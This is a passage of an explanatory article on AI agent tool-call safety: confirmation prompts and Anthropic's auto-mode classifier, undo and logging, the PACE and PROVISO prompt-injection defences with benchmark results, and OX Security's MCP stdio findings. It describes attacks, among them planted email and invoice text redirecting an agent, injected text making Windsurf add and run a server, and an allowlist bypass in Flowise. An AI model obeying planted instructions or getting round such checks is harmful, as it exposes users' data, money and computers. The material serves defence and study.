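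Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model trained to sort actions into safe and risky) reviews each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the total blocked to 943 and still let 110 dangerous commands through.

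Many users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Some had written rules that looked narrower but weren't, such as always allowing Python, which can run any program the model writes.

Confirmation prompts are more useful when they are rare. If the to-do manager asks before every easily reversed `add_todo` call, its users will probably click through the prompt for `delete_all` too. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

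### Undo and logging

If the user approves `delete_all` by habit, a 30-day bin like the one described earlier can still save her list. One action should restore all 40 items. The plugin's token must not have permission to empty the bin, or the model could empty it while completing the deletion. For `email_list`, the equivalent is a short delay before sending.

Keeping deleted data is a privacy problem for users who want it gone, such as someone who deletes a note about her health. OpenAI also tells developers to respect deletion requests and publish how long they keep data. The service could offer permanent deletion on its own website, where the model can't use it.

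A log doesn't prevent wrong calls, but it can show that a call removed an item the user might otherwise think they forgot to write down. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes insufficient logging and monitoring among its categories of MCP threats. For business customers, OpenAI logs the user, time, inputs and result of each app call. Nobody can alter the log files once they are written, but OpenAI keeps them for only 30 days, so customers who want a longer record have to download them.

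A log of `delete_all` may not show what was deleted or why. The call has no inputs, so the log will contain the lost items only if the service lists them in its reply. The developer's log may also lack the sentence that caused the call, because OpenAI advises developers to store an identifier instead of the text of prompts. To find out why the model emptied the list, she would need to match her log with the host's record of the conversation.

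### Deciding by where the inputs came from

The limits described so far apply equally to calls prompted by the user and calls prompted by a planted email. Two defences published in October 2026 are meant to distinguish between them just before a call runs.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the user's request into a set of permissions that specify what the agent may do, to what and with which inputs. Only the user's request can grant permissions, so text in an email or a tool description can't add any. PACE compares the effects of each proposed call with these permissions. It also traces where the call's inputs came from, and can block a dangerous call that untrusted text may have influenced. If the user asks what she has to do today, her request permits reading the list but not emailing it, so PACE should refuse the `email_list` call requested in the stranger's item.

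The researchers tested PACE on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The attack figures are for whichever group of attacks worked best.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without PACE | With PACE | Task score without PACE | With PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 62.59% | 59.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.84% | 5.09% | 75.68% | 75.25% |
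| GPT-5.6-luna | 100.0% | 8.11% | 73.77% | 72.05% |

A determined attacker would revise the text after each failure. When the researchers automated this for 30 forbidden actions, the attack succeeded on 21 without PACE and on none with it. With so few cases, the true success rate with PACE could be as high as about 11%. PACE did less well on one part of another benchmark, InjecAgent, where GPT-5.6-luna still followed 30.77% of attacks, down from 50.5%.

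The permission check seems to provide most of the protection. In a smaller test on AgentDojo tasks with Qwen, it stopped every attack on its own, while the task score fell from 76.8% to 64.6%. Tracing the inputs also stopped every attack, but the score fell to 13.6%. Useful calls often depend on something the agent has read, so a rule that blocks calls influenced by outside text will block many useful ones too.

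On the full benchmarks, PACE lowered task scores by at most about three points, but in the smaller test the score on one set of tasks, AgentDyn, fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. PACE also needs a written definition of every tool's effects, and it blocks tools that have none. If the definition of `list_todos` left out that the tool erases old items, PACE would let the call through. Li and colleagues analyse a strict version of PACE mathematically, but the version they tested can release some calls that the tracing step would block.

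*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to decide whether an agent's proposed action should go ahead. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but a line in the invoice asks for payment to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice but must take the recipient from the user. PROVISO labels text by its source and compares the proposed action with an alternative, which can be a refusal or another way of doing the task. In a test of single tool calls, it missed 1 of 340 unsafe calls and blocked 5 of 367 harmless ones.

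On AgentDojo, 0.28% of attacks succeeded against PROVISO, and the agent completed 85.41% of its tasks under attack and 87.63% otherwise. PROVISO chose between two complete attempts at each task, each based on an existing defence, BIPIA or DRIFT. BIPIA alone let through 0.20% of attacks and DRIFT alone 0.32%, and the agent completed about 81% of tasks with either. Much of PROVISO's security therefore probably comes from these defences, and its own contribution was mainly to pick the attempt that completed the task.

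The host has to run both attempts in a resettable copy of the environment to choose like this, and few plugin developers could provide such a copy of someone else's service. The network also needs labelled examples from each new setting. Nobody has tested the network against attackers who adapt to it, and Yan and colleagues recommend using it alongside permissions and confirmation.

Neither defence was designed mainly to stop mistakes like the `delete_all` call. The words "start fresh" came from the user herself, so tracing their source would reveal nothing suspicious. PACE would block the call only if its software did not treat her words as permission to delete.

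### Who is responsible for commands that MCP runs

All of these limits apply to tool calls, but a local MCP server can do damage before the model calls any tool. The host connects to a local server by running a command that starts it, then exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio). *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published by the security company OX Security in April 2026, called this a design flaw in MCP. Anthropic had told the company that it was expected behaviour.

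The official software kits for building on MCP include code that starts a server by running whatever command it receives. OX Security found that if the command doesn't start a server, the kit returns an error only after the command has run. A developer who lets users enter the command on a web form therefore lets them run anything on her company's computers, and the kit doesn't warn her. The researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms this way and reported the problem to more than 30 projects.

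So many teams made the same mistake that blaming each one separately seems inadequate. The researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers" (*AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*). flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* describes the changes they wanted, including a list of permitted commands and a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to switch on before using commands that can vary. A change in the official kits would reach thousands of projects as they updated.

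Anthropic replied that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change", meaning a change to the settings file that holds the command. There is a good case for this view, since the function exists to start programs and most programming languages have one like it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that a malicious local server can already run any code once someone starts it. Stdio "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants to limit a server's privileges has to isolate it. A developer who passes untrusted text to such a function is making a well-known mistake that isn't specific to MCP.

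A list of permitted commands would also help less than it seems, because many servers start with Python or a similar program, which can itself run any command. The platform Flowise allowed only certain commands, but researchers at OX Security got round this by passing their own command as an option to a permitted one.

Anthropic's point about permission works best for a person installing a server on her own laptop. On a hosted platform, the person who approves the command may be the attacker, and the computer belongs to someone else. Permission can also fail on a laptop. OX Security used planted text to make the model in the coding program Windsurf add a server to the settings file, and Windsurf ran the command without asking the user.

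Some of the platforms made mistakes of their own. Letta's web page offered only remote connections, but its server still accepted a stdio command from any logged-in user who altered the request. Letta could have fixed this without any change to MCP by making the server reject these commands.

OX Security makes a stronger case for changing the default than for calling the design a flaw. The function is meant to start programs, but requiring developers to turn on a "dangerous mode" would add only one line of code and would warn those who hadn't realised that a web form could reach the function. OX Security estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable and found about 7,000 that were publicly accessible. Anthropic did not change the design. It later updated its security guidance to advise caution with stdio, according to ITPro, and left developers responsible for checking what they pass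 to it.
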